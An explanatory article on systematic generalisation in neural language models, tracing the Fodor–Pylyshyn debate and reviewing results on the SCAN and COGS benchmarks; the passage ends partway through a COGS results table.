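# Compositionality in neural language models: can systematic generalisation to new word combinations be learned from data?

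## What systematic generalisation means and why neural networks were said to lack it

Systematic generalisation is the correct handling of new combinations of known parts. People do it whenever they learn a word. Someone who learns the verb "to dax" can understand "dax twice" and "sing and dax" without having heard either phrase. "Dax" is a nonce word, a word invented to rule out prior knowledge. Lake and Baroni used this example in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), where they investigated whether neural networks can generalise in the same way. A neural network is a computer model built from many simple connected units. Training on examples sets the strengths of the connections, called weights.

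In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn claimed in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that the neural networks of their day lacked systematic generalisation and therefore could not be models of the mind. Researchers have argued ever since over whether networks can learn this ability from examples, and many experiments on language and neural networks respond to Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim.

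### Compositionality, systematicity and productivity

Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of an expression is determined by the meanings of its parts and the way they are combined. Someone who knows "brown", "cow" and how English combines adjectives with nouns can work out that a brown cow is a cow and is brown. The idiom "kick the bucket" is an exception, because its meaning, "die", can't be worked out from "kick" and "bucket". Philosophers often credit the principle to the logician Gottlob Frege. According to Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Frege never stated it outright. His former student Rudolf Carnap did, named it after him, and used it to design artificial languages for mathematics and science. Linguists and psychologists came to treat it as a hypothesis about what speakers do in their heads only after Noam Chomsky's work on grammar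 in the 1950s and 1960s.

On its own, the principle of compositionality claims very little. It requires that some function map the meanings of the parts to the meaning of the whole, but it doesn't specify what the parts are or what they mean. An idiom like "kick the bucket" can be made to fit by counting it as one long word. Every sentence in the language could be treated the same way, and the principle would then be true but explain nothing. For this reason, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, a survey of tests of systematicity, consider the principle trivial or even vacuous until someone specifies a syntax (which expressions there are and how they are built) and a semantics (what they mean).

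The philosopher Gareth Evans illustrated the difficulty with a toy language, which Russin and colleagues retell. The language has ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred possible sentences of the form "a is F". One speaker might know the twenty word meanings and a rule for joining them, while another might have memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. The two would agree on all hundred sentences. Evans proposed to tell them apart by adding a new name in a single sentence, "z is F", and checking whether each speaker also understands "z is G" and "z is H". The speaker who knows the rule will, but the one who memorised sentences will have learned only what "z is F" means. The "dax" example works in the same way, with a verb in place of a name.

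Systematicity is a link between abilities, so that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn showed how remarkable this is by imagining someone who learns English from an enormous phrase book. This person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker is like that. But people do learn vocabulary piecemeal, and can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer", so systematicity is a property of how they master grammar rather than vocabulary.

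Productivity, in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, is the ability to handle expressions longer or more deeply nested than any encountered before. For example, most people can understand "This is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat that lived ...", and could still understand it with another clause or two added.

### The argument of 1988

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, a movement of the 1980s that modelled thinking with networks of simple units. They accepted that both sides believed in mental representations, inner states that stand for things in the world, but the two sides disagreed about whether those representations have parts. The older view, which Fodor and Pylyshyn called "classical", models the mind on a computer that manipulates symbols. It holds that complex representations contain simpler ones as constituents and get their meaning from them. It also holds that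 mental processes respond to this structure, so that one operation can apply to every representation of a given form.

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated the difference between Classical and connectionist systems with two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there, it writes P. The expression "A and B" contains the expression "A" as a part. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" connected to a node labelled "A", and activity in the first causes activity in the second. The first node has no parts, although its label does, and removing the labels would not change how the machine runs.

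Fodor and Pylyshyn would have preferred to start their argument from productivity, but that requires an idealisation, because nobody understands infinitely many sentences. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had rejected this idealisation, pointing out that people get lost in sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such sentences overload memory, and that the one about Jack's house has just as much nesting but gives no trouble. They then set the matter aside and argued from systematicity, which anyone can observe in ordinary speakers without imagining unlimited memory.

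Sentence structure explains systematicity. If "John loves Mary" has the structure noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, and "John" and "Mary" are both noun phrases, then a person who has mastered the pattern can also form "Mary loves John" without learning it separately. For the sentences to be related in meaning as well, each word must contribute roughly the same thing to both, so systematicity requires compositionality. If sentences were unstructured wholes, understanding one would not help a person understand the other, just as knowing the word "rabbit" does not help a person know the word "tree".

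Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the argument from language to thought. Understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, so a person who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this in the same way, arguing that the two thoughts must share constituents. They then applied the argument to animals. It would be strange, they argued, to find a creature that could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn the reverse. They admitted that this was an empirical question and said they were prepared to bet on the answer.

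The last stage concerns networks in which each thought is a node without parts. Nothing in such a network ties the node for one thought to the node for another. A designer could build one that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or one that handles premises with one, three or five conjuncts but fails on those with two, four or six. People do not show gaps like these. The Classical theory predicts their absence, which is a problem for connectionism.

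Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a theory must explain why all minds are systematic, not merely permit systematic minds. A designer could build a network without gaps by adding a node for "Mary loves John" wherever there is one for "John loves Mary", but this would show only that connectionist networks can be systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore held that connectionists must name a mechanism that produces only systematic networks, and the only one they knew of was a system of structured symbols.

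They also conceded that a network can implement a symbol system, much as the circuits of a conventional computer do, and they had "no principled objection" to connectionism as an account of how brains carry out symbol processing. Connectionism would then be a theory about hardware, and would constrain psychology no more than biophysics does. Russin and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma in which networks either fail to match human behaviour, or match it by implementing a Classical system and so offer no new account of the mind.

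*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) sides with the 1988 argument but says that a training method that reliably gave networks compositional abilities by learning from examples would count against it. A single network with those abilities would not, because the argument sets no limit on what a network can implement. This shifts the question from what networks can be built to do to what they come to do through training.

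### The replies

Some critics attacked the argument's logic. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out, as Russin and colleagues report, that the argument rests on basic features of networks, which a network that implements a symbol system also has. Taken at face value, the argument would therefore prove that symbol systems running on networks are unsystematic, which nobody believes. The computer scientist Robert Hadley noted that a programmer can also make a Classical system fail at systematicity, so Classical architecture does not guarantee the property either. These objections are serious if the argument is meant as a proof of impossibility, but much less so if it is a demand for an explanation, which is how most experimenters have taken it.

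Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, sort the remaining replies into two kinds. One is that people are less systematic and rule-like than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued along these lines that "coffee" has a somewhat different meaning in "can with coffee", "tree with coffee" and "man with coffee", with only a family resemblance among the uses. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such shifts would make it hard to see why some simple inferences are valid. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris, but it is hard to see why this should follow if "slower than" changed its meaning between the premises. This is a good argument against large shifts in meaning, but it doesn't rule out small ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn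 themselves required only that a word make "approximately" the same contribution everywhere, and said it was uncertain how systematic natural languages are. How far people depart from strict rules has to be measured, and a fair test of a network needs human results for comparison.

The other reply is that richer networks can be systematic. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had never renounced structured representations and had often tried to build them into networks. Smolensky went on to design networks with internal compositional structure, which he meant as a real alternative to symbol processing. Such work shows that networks can have structure, but when a designer builds the structure in by hand, the work provides little evidence about learning. Lake and Baroni (2023) go further, claiming that a standard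 network can reach human-like systematicity through training alone.

### From connectionist networks to transformers

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by the connection weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. During training, a program compares the network's output with the correct answer and uses backpropagation to adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. These basics have hardly changed since the 1980s, though networks now have far more weights and train on far more data.

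Many tests of systematic generalisation use a sequence-to-sequence model, a network that reads one string of symbols and writes another. For example, it might read the command "jump twice" and write the actions JUMP JUMP. An encoder turns the input into lists of numbers, called vectors, and a decoder produces the output one symbol at a time. In the models Lake and Baroni tested in 2018, the encoder and decoder were both recurrent networks, which take in a sequence word by word. A basic recurrent network has to compress everything it has read so far into a single vector, which it updates at each step.

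The transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the usual design for language models, removes this bottleneck. It processes all positions of the input in parallel and passes information directly between them by a mechanism called attention. For each position, learned weights produce three vectors: a query, which encodes what information would be useful there; a key, which encodes what information the position has to offer; and a value, the content to pass on. The calculation is

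Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions and d is the length of a query or key vector. The product QKᵀ scores how well each query matches each key. The softmax function turns the scores for each position into weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. At the position of a verb, for instance, a query might match the key of the noun that is its object, so that the noun's content flows to the verb. No designer specifies this. Training settles what the queries and keys encode.

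Russin and colleagues think that, at first sight, transformers largely retain the features that troubled Fodor and Pylyshyn in 1988, since they have no explicit rules and no built-in sensitivity to constituents. Lake and Baroni, in 2023, point to features that the 1988 argument did not envision, including attention and the use of the same weights at every position. Apart from a signal for its place in the sentence, "Mary" gets the same starting vector whether Mary loves or is loved, so the two uses start out more closely related than they would as two unrelated nodes. But whether the trained network treats the word alike in both places depends on training, because the design does not guarantee it.

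A network can learn "dax" in two ways, and the experiments use both. In in-weights learning, the researcher adds examples with "dax" to the training data, and training adjusts the network's weights to fit them. In-context learning leaves the weights fixed. The examples are included in the input with the question, and the network has to learn the word from them. A person told what "dax" means in conversation seems closer to in-context learning, though the comparison is loose because people also remember the word the following week.

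### How much a test demands

To test generalisation, researchers split a dataset into training items and test items. A random split draws both sets from the same probability distribution, so the test items are in-distribution. Each may be new as a whole, but it resembles items in the training set. A systematic split makes the test items new in a chosen respect, for example by keeping every phrase that combines "jump" with another word out of the training set. These test items are out-of-distribution. Lake and Baroni found that recurrent networks were almost faultless on a random split but failed badly when they had to combine other words with a verb that had appeared in training only on its own.

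The usual score is exact-match accuracy, the share of test items for which the whole output string is correct. An output with one wrong symbol out of thirty scores zero, the same as gibberish. This keeps lucky guesses out of the results, but a network whose outputs are nearly right can still get a low score.

Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, defined three levels of novelty for test sentences, which remain the most convenient measure of what a test requires.

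A network with weak systematicity can process new sentences as long as every word has already appeared in training in every position it can occupy. If the network is trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", the sentence "Mary loves John" is new, but each of its words has already appeared in the same position.

A quasi-systematic network can also process sentences that contain embedded sentences, such as "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", but only because training included a simple sentence, such as "Jane saw Tom", with "Tom" in the same position.

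A network is strongly systematic if it can handle words in positions where they never appeared in training, in both simple and embedded sentences. Hadley gave the example of a girl at the zoo whose mother points and says "this is an otter". Minutes later the girl may say that this otter is chasing the other one, using "otter" as the subject of a sentence although she has never heard it used that way. Hadley cited experiments in which young children understood newly taught nouns in sentences within minutes, and concluded that people are strongly systematic. Someone who has met "dax" only in isolation and can use it in "dax twice" shows the same kind of ability.

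Judged by these levels, some impressive results require little systematicity. Mark St. John and James McClelland trained a network to turn simple sentences into descriptions of who did what to whom. With ten nouns, ten verbs, and active and passive forms, there were 10 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 2,000 possible sentences. They trained the network on 1,750 and tested it on the other 250, and it got 97% of the new ones right. Hadley calculated that any given noun fills any given position in a tenth of the sentences, or 200. Training could have missed that noun in that position only if all 200 were among the 250 test sentences, which is extremely unlikely if the selection was random, as he assumed. The network had therefore almost certainly seen every word in every position, so its 97% was evidence of only weak systematicity.

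Vegner and colleagues conjecture that weak systematicity gives a model no productivity, because a sentence longer than any in training must put at least one word in a new position, and that strong systematicity gives it full productivity.

### Behaviour and representation

All of these tests measure a network's behaviour, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about its internal representations. Vegner and colleagues argue for separating systematic behaviour, which is correct output on new combinations, from systematic representation, which is an internal coding that reuses the same parts in the same way. They attribute much of the confusion in the field to treating results about one as results about the other.

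Psychologists have faced this problem when testing whether animals grasp the relation "same". Experimenters showed animals a pair of matching shapes, such as two red ones, and let them choose between another matching pair and a mismatched one. Some animals chose correctly, but later work showed that certain of them were responding to the amount of variety in the set of items, which does not require the concept of sameness. A network can take the same sort of shortcut, so good performance is evidence of systematicity only if the test cannot be passed without it. Hadley's count of St. John and McClelland's sentences is a check on whether a test meets this condition.

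If a network passes a sound test of systematic behaviour, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that it must have systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues regard passing as support for that conclusion, but want proof from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network compute. If such a study found systematic behaviour without systematic representations, it would directly answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge.

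A failure can also have more than one explanation. A small child who does not search for a hidden toy may not understand that it still exists, or may just have lost interest, and developmental psychologists have argued for decades over which. Vegner and colleagues see the same problem in networks with several components, where one component may represent its input in a way that would support systematic behaviour, but a later one may spoil the result before it reaches the output.

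## SCAN: using a verb seen only on its own

To test networks on the "dax" problem, Lake and Baroni built a language small enough that they could control every combination in the training data. They called it SCAN, short for "Simplified version of the CommAI Navigation tasks". SCAN pairs simple English commands with the sequences of actions that carry them out.

### How a command becomes a string of actions

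SCAN's commands use thirteen words: the verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump", plus "turn", "left", "right", "opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after". The answers use six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right).

Four verbs, including "jump", can stand alone or take a direction. "Jump left" means turn left and then jump. "Jump opposite left" means turn left twice and then jump. "Jump around left" means turn left and then jump, with the whole sequence done four times. A fifth verb, "turn", always takes a direction, and combines with "opposite" and "around" in much the same way. This gives 34 phrases, which are the four bare verbs and 30 combinations of five verbs, two directions and three forms (the direction alone, with "opposite" or with "around"). Each phrase can also take "twice" or "thrice", making 102. A command is either one of these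 phrases or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,910 commands. The list is finite because the grammar is not recursive, meaning that no phrase can contain another phrase of its own kind. The longest commands have nine words, and the longest answers have 48 actions.

Lake and Baroni also wrote an interpretation function, a set of rules that turns any command into its actions. If ⟦x⟧ stands for the actions that x describes, the command "jump opposite left and walk thrice" needs these rules:

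- ⟦x₁ and x₂⟧ = ⟦x₁⟧ ⟦x₂⟧
- ⟦u opposite left⟧ = ⟦turn opposite left⟧ ⟦u⟧
- ⟦turn opposite left⟧ = LTURN LTURN
- ⟦x thrice⟧ = ⟦x⟧ ⟦x⟧ ⟦x⟧
- ⟦jump⟧ = JUMP and ⟦walk⟧ = WALK

The rule for "and" splits the command into "jump opposite left" and "walk thrice" and puts their actions in that order. The "opposite left" rule, with "jump" as u, gives LTURN LTURN JUMP. The "thrice" rule, with "walk" as x, gives WALK WALK WALK. The whole answer is LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. If the command used "after" instead of "and", the actions for "walk thrice" would come first.

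The letter u can stand for any of the four verbs, and no rule for "opposite", "around" or "thrice" mentions a particular verb. A learner who has these rules and learns that "jump" means JUMP can therefore carry out "jump around left after jump twice" without further examples.

### What the recurrent networks could do

Lake and Baroni trained 180 designs of recurrent network, with and without attention, five times each from different random starting weights. The designs included basic recurrent networks as well as LSTMs and GRUs, which have gates that control what the network keeps in memory from one word to the next. Each run had 100,000 training steps, with one command and its answer per step. The design that did best across all the tests was an LSTM with two layers and no attention.

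The random split put 80% of the commands in the training set and 20% in the test set. The best design got 99.8% of the test commands exactly right. The best overall design reached about 54% after training on 2% of the commands, and about 93% after training on 4%. However, even with the 2% sample, every test command without "and" or "after" had also appeared in training, on average eight times, either alone or as half of a longer command, so the network mostly had to join familiar halves in new pairs.

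The length split put all 16,990 commands with answers of up to 22 actions into training and kept the 3,920 commands with answers of 24 to 48 actions for the test. The best design on this split, a GRU with attention, scored 20.8%, and the design that did best overall scored 13.8%. Nearly all the correct answers were among the shortest in the test set, and accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions. The correct answers also came only from commands of eight or nine words, the same length as every training command with an answer of twenty or more actions. The network therefore succeeded where the test most resembled the training data. It failed on commands like "jump around left thrice", which has four words but needs 24 actions.

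One possible explanation is that the networks stopped too early. Lake and Baroni tested this by preventing the networks from ending an answer before it reached the right length. The GRU's score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, but the LSTM's rose only from 13.8% to 23.6%, so stopping early was only part of the problem.

The added-primitive split comes closest to the "dax" example. The training set included one basic command only on its own, along with every command that did not contain it. The test set was all the longer commands that contained it. Lake and Baroni ran this with "turn left" and with "jump", repeating the isolated command until it made up about a tenth of all training steps. The highest score by any design was 90.3% for "turn left" and 1.2% for "jump". The best overall design scored 0.08% for "jump".

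"Turn left" and "jump" differ in how often their actions appear in the training answers. A network that never sees "turn left twice" in training still often produces LTURN, because commands such as "walk left and jump left" have answers that contain it (LTURN WALK LTURN JUMP). When "jump" is the isolated command, JUMP appears in training only as the answer to that command. Lake and Baroni suggested that experience with the output symbol made the difference. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) tested this by changing the meaning of "jump" to WALK throughout the dataset, so that the isolated verb had an action the network already knew from longer answers. The paper concluded that this familiarity produced the high scores.

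The errors also make the "turn left" result look less like rule-following. In a typical run of the best overall design, all 45 errors were on commands in which one half was only "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network answered "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left", which is hard to imagine of a person who understood the words.

Lake and Baroni compared the vectors that the encoder produced after reading "jump" and other commands, using a similarity scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction and 0 means unrelated. "Run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look" and 0.65 to "walk". The closest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so nothing it had learned about them carried over to "jump".

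Lake and Baroni found a similar failure outside SCAN. They trained an LSTM to translate short English sentences into French and included the sentence "I am daxy" ("je suis daxiste") 1,000 times in the training data. The network then correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy", but all eight with "tired", an adjective that appeared in 80 different constructions in training.

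### Whether the test was fair

Networks usually do badly on data unlike their training data, and Lake and Baroni acknowledged that their result could be read as a trivial confirmation of this. They argued that the training data contained everything needed to learn the rules, since it showed each modifier applied to many verbs. But the rules help only if the learner also recognises "jump" as a verb like "walk", and the training data gives little evidence of that. Lake and Baroni suspected that people would manage, though they did not test any in this study, and accepted that the setup might be "too opaque for a computational model".

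They therefore added a few longer "jump" commands to the training set. The best design then got 38.3% of the remaining "jump" commands right with 8 added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. They concluded that the failure was not caused by a lack of evidence about "jump", because a system with rules would not need so many examples.

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, soon weakened that conclusion. They repeated the experiments with attention and with a validation set, a small sample held back from training that showed them when to stop. A single added "jump" command was now enough to bring the average scores of their four designs to between 29.5% and 70.9%, and eight brought them to between 88% and 99%. The same changes helped in translation, where a GRU got 70.8% of the "daxy" sentences right from English to French. These networks could combine a verb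 with modifiers once they had met it in a combination or two, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in recognising "jump" as a verb. With no such examples, though, their best score on "jump" was still only 12.5%. (Later researchers changed the training set in other ways.)

A later split makes it harder to blame the whole failure on missing evidence. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested whether networks could combine familiar modifiers. One test withheld every command containing "around right" from training but kept commands such as "jump around left", "walk right" and "jump opposite right". Recurrent networks failed this test even though, as *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) points out, they had plenty of evidence that "left" and "right" behave alike everywhere else.

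### What a high score is worth

Bastings and colleagues also objected that a network can do well on parts of SCAN without composing in any interesting way. A decoder normally receives the action it has just produced as an input to its next step. In SCAN it hardly needs this input, because a network can produce most answers by moving a pointer along the command, translating word by word and counting repetitions. Bastings and colleagues tested this by removing the input. Without it, the networks still scored 100% on the random split and did better on "turn left", where basic recurrent networks scored 92.0% instead of 81.1% and GRUs scored 90.8% instead of 59.1%.

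They then reversed the task, so that the network reads the actions and writes a command, and called it NACS. This is harder because several commands can fit the same actions. Four left turns might be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", and the network has to remember which one it has started to write. Any command that leads back to the right actions counts as correct. On the random split of NACS, the intact networks with attention scored 99.8%, while the simplified ones scored 61.1% and 51.2%. Cutting the connection also made a GRU slightly worse at translating between English and French. A design that suits SCAN may therefore be a poor choice for real language.

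The objection is strong against high scores on the random and "turn left" splits. It does not apply to Lake and Baroni's original "jump" split, where the simplified networks scored only 2.7% and 0.7%. Hadley's levels of systematicity help explain why the splits differ so much. Vegner and colleagues suspect that the random split requires only weak systematicity, since even a 2% sample probably includes every phrase in every position. They judge that the length split requires at least quasi-systematicity, and that the added-primitive split is meant to test strong systematicity, though without embedded sentences.

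That last judgement fits "jump" but not "turn left". A network trained without "turn left twice" has been trained on "turn right twice" and "walk left twice", so it has seen each word of the new command in the same position. By Hadley's definition, it needs only weak systematicity to get the command right. A network that gets "jump twice" right has generalised "jump" to a position where it never appeared in training.

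### Networks that treat all verbs alike

If a network fails because it does not know that "jump" is a verb like "walk", a designer can supply that knowledge. Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*, did this with a mathematical property called equivariance. A function f is equivariant to a set of changes if making a change to the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f first and then making the matching change to the output:

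f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is a command and g is a shift along the list "walk", "look", "run", "jump", which returns to the start after "jump". The same shift applies to the actions WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP. Shifting "walk twice" by three places gives "jump twice", and shifting its answer, WALK WALK, by the same amount gives JUMP JUMP. An equivariant network that has learned "walk twice" is therefore equally likely to answer "jump twice" correctly. Gordon and colleagues rebuilt each component of an LSTM with attention so that the equation holds whatever the weights are. Their network scored 99.1% on the "jump" split and 92.0% on "around right", but only 15.9% on the length split, where treating verbs as interchangeable helps little.

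White and Cotterell (2022), in *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment*, pointed out a limit to this design. A shift changes all the verbs in a command together, so from "walk after run" the network is guaranteed to generalise to only four of the sixteen commands of the form "verb after verb". Their own network has two components. One decides which word of the command each action comes from, and receives only the class of each word, so that "walk left after run" reaches it as "verb, direction, after, verb". The other translates a single word into a single action. Once the first component has learned the correct matching, each verb can change independently. In one set of sixteen commands that they tracked during training, all the commands came to have the same probability. The network scored 100% on both the "jump" and "around right" splits, and 28.5% on the length split.

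Both designs need a person to sort the words into classes before training. White and Cotterell used the class of verbs for the "jump" split and the class of directions for "around right", so the choice of class reflected what each test withheld. The two matching lists also fix the meaning of "jump", because a network that has learned "walk" as WALK can only translate "jump" as JUMP. When *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) reused the network of Gordon and colleagues on a task with eight verbs, the experimenters had to extend the list themselves. White and Cotterell call the need for predefined classes a key limitation because it makes the approach hard to apply outside artificial datasets. English has thousands of verbs, and they are not fully interchangeable. For example, "sleep" cannot replace "devour" in "they devour the cake".

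White and Cotterell also list the scores of a 2019 network by Jake Russin and others that separated word order from word meaning but was not equivariant. With this more general assumption, the network scored 91.0% on the new verb, "jump", but only 28.9% on the new pair of modifiers, "around right".

### Training data enlarged by swapping fragments

Another remedy changes the training data instead of the network. *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (Andreas, 2019) introduces GECA, a procedure that makes new training examples from existing ones. It assumes that if two fragments share even one context, either can replace the other everywhere. From "the cat sang", "the wug sang" and "the cat daxed", it generates "the wug daxed".

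In SCAN, a fragment can pair a word in the command with its action in the answer. The training set contains "walk" with the answer WALK and "jump" with the answer JUMP. These examples are identical once the verb and its action are removed, so GECA treats the two verb-action pairs as interchangeable. It can then turn "walk left twice", with the answer LTURN WALK LTURN WALK, into "jump left twice", with the answer LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.

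GECA added 395 examples to the 12,620 in the "jump" split, and the accuracy of an LSTM trained on the enlarged set rose from 0% to 87%. On "around right", accuracy rose from 0% to 82%. GECA used no information about which words the test would target, and many of the examples it produced did not involve them. Only 5% of the "jump" test commands and 1% of the "around right" ones were among the new examples, so the gains did not come simply from training on the test commands.

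GECA assumes less than a method given a list of verbs, but Andreas stressed that its assumption is false as a general principle of language. In English, pairs like the noun "record" and the verb "record" would lead GECA to treat many nouns and verbs as interchangeable. Andreas also found that success on "jump" depended on three training examples, the bare commands "run", "walk" and "look". Without them, GECA could not produce any new "jump" commands, and the test score would fall to zero, although the network's training accuracy would stay the same. An ordinary network sees the same three examples, but nothing in its training rewards it for using them to classify "jump".

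*Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* objects that GECA defeats the purpose of the split, because the network is no longer trained on "jump" only on its own. This is right about the network. Its 87% is close to the 88.4% that Lake and Baroni obtained by adding 32 longer "jump" commands by hand, and in both cases the training data included the verb in combination. GECA makes the step from the isolated verb to its combinations, so the score measures GECA and the network together.

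Later procedures relied less on a fixed rule. *Learning to Recombine and Resample Data for Compositional Generalization* (2020) described a network that learns to recombine examples, but it did slightly worse than GECA on both splits. CSL, a method from *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation* (2021), did better than GECA and could derive many more new examples from the same data. Meta-learning for compositionality, which Lake and Baroni introduced in 2023, also makes verbs interchangeable through the training data, by giving commands different meanings in different training examples.

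### What specialised systems reach now

Specialised systems solved the original splits some time ago. White and Cotterell credit a 2020 system by Qian Liu and others with 100% on every split in their comparison, including length. That system had an added memory and learned by trial and error to find the functions that phrases stand for. More recently, in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), Noviello, Beger and colleagues reported that their system, MIRAGE, scored 99.35% on the length split and 99.65% on "jump".

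MIRAGE combines a small transformer with a separate module that extracts a library of rules from examples and ranks them, so that the rule for "turn left", for instance, applies before the rule for "twice". The transformer trains on a stream of randomly generated grammars, never on SCAN, and learns to carry out one step of analysis when the rules are part of its input. To interpret a SCAN command, the transformer analyses the innermost phrases, and the system replaces each with a single symbol and stores what the symbol stands for. These steps repeat until no structure is left.

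This design assumes much less about particular words than a list of verbs does, but it depends on the rules being right. When Noviello and colleagues removed the ranking, accuracy on the full set of commands fell from 99.59% to 71.92%. When they made the rules slightly wrong, changing by one or two the number of phrases each rule expects on either side of its key word, accuracy fell to 0.065%.

They also trained ordinary transformers directly on SCAN, and these repeated the pattern of 2018, with 99.85% on the random split, 13.58% on length and 0.40% on "jump". Adding the correct rule library to the transformer's input did not help with "jump", where the score was 0.03%. (Large language models, which have met "jump" in countless sentences before they ever see SCAN, are a different case.)

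## COGS: turning new sentences into logical forms

SCAN leaves out most of English grammar. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) introduces a test that is closer to ordinary language. A network reads an English sentence and has to write its logical form, a formula that represents the sentence's meaning.

Kim and Linzen generated the sentences with a grammar of 403 common nouns, 100 names and 113 verbs. It produces simple statements, passives, infinitives such as "planned to crawl", and sentences embedded in other sentences. According to an earlier study of five collections of English text, these types make up 70–80% of the sentences people use. The grammar does little to keep the sentences plausible, so it can produce "The creature grew Charlie".

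### One sentence, symbol by symbol

The logical form of "A hedgehog ate the cake" is:

`*cake(x4) ; hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

Each x stands for a thing or an event, and its number is the position of the matching word, counting from zero, so "hedgehog" is word 1, "ate" is word 2 and "cake" is word 4. `hedgehog(x1)` means that x1 is a hedgehog. The asterisk in `*cake(x4)` marks "the", and phrases with "the" come first, followed by a semicolon. The event of eating is x2, its agent (the one who eats) is x1, and its theme (the thing eaten) is x4.

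"Hedgehog" appears in the training data only as a subject, in a single example. One of the test sentences is "The baby liked the hedgehog", and its logical form is:

`*baby(x1) ; *hedgehog(x4) ; like.agent(x2, x1) AND like.theme(x2, x4)`

The network has to link the hedgehog to the verb as its theme, as it has seen with many other nouns but never with this one. Some test sentences put the word inside an embedded sentence, as in "A girl said that Emma called the hedgehog". Getting these right takes strong systematicity by Hadley's definition.

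### Twenty-one types of generalisation

The hedgehog case is an example of lexical generalisation, which means using a known word in a known structure where it has not appeared before. Eighteen of the 21 types in COGS are lexical. Nine of them give a noun, name or verb a new role, and in five of these the training data contains the word only in isolation, like "jump" in SCAN. Six move a verb between related patterns, for example from active to passive. The other three depend on the kind of verb. In "The cobra froze", the cobra is the theme because it undergoes the freezing, whereas in "The dog smiled" the dog is the agent. A network trained on "cobra" only as an agent must use what it has learned about "freeze" to assign the right role.

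Three types require structural generalisation, which means handling sentence structures that did not occur in training. In one, modifiers such as "on the plate" attach only to objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") and only to subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). The other two concern the depth of nesting, either of embedded sentences ("Emma said that Noah knew that...") or of modifiers ("the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor"). Training sentences have at most two levels of nesting, and test sentences have between three and twelve.

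The training set has 24,155 examples. Most are sampled from the grammar, 140 give the meanings of single words, and 15 introduce the words that the lexical types test. Kim and Linzen gave most of these words a single example, citing psychological studies in which people learned a word's meaning from one use in context. The generalisation set has 1,000 sentences of each type.

### The original results

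Kim and Linzen trained a transformer with two encoder layers and two decoder layers, and two LSTMs of similar size, one of which read each sentence in both directions. All three were trained only on COGS. On 3,000 new sentences from the same grammar, the transformer reached 96% exact-match accuracy and the LSTMs 99%. On the generalisation set, the transformer reached 35%, the ordinary LSTM 32% and the two-way LSTM 16%. Each figure is the average of five runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The standard deviation between runs was six to eight percentage points, so a single run is weak evidence about a design.

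The 35% average combines very different scores. The table gives the transformer's accuracy on some of the types, as reported by Kim and Linzen, first with one example of each tested word and then with 100.

| Training | Test | 1 example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crocodile blessed William | A muffin was blessed | 99% | 99% |
| Henry liked a cockroach | The cockroach ate the bat | 87% | 86% |
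| The cobra helped a dog | The cobra froze | 69% | 84% |
| A hedgehog ate the cake | The baby liked the hedgehog | 31% | 86% |
| shark | A shark examined the child | 17% | 83% |
| Paula | The child helped Paula | 0% | 23% |
| crawl | A baby planned to crawl | 0% | 89% |
| Noah ate the cake on the plate | The cake on the table burned | 0% | 0% |
| Two levels of embedded sentences | Three to twelve levels | 0% | 0% |
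| Two levels of modifiers | Three to twelve levels | 0% | 0% |

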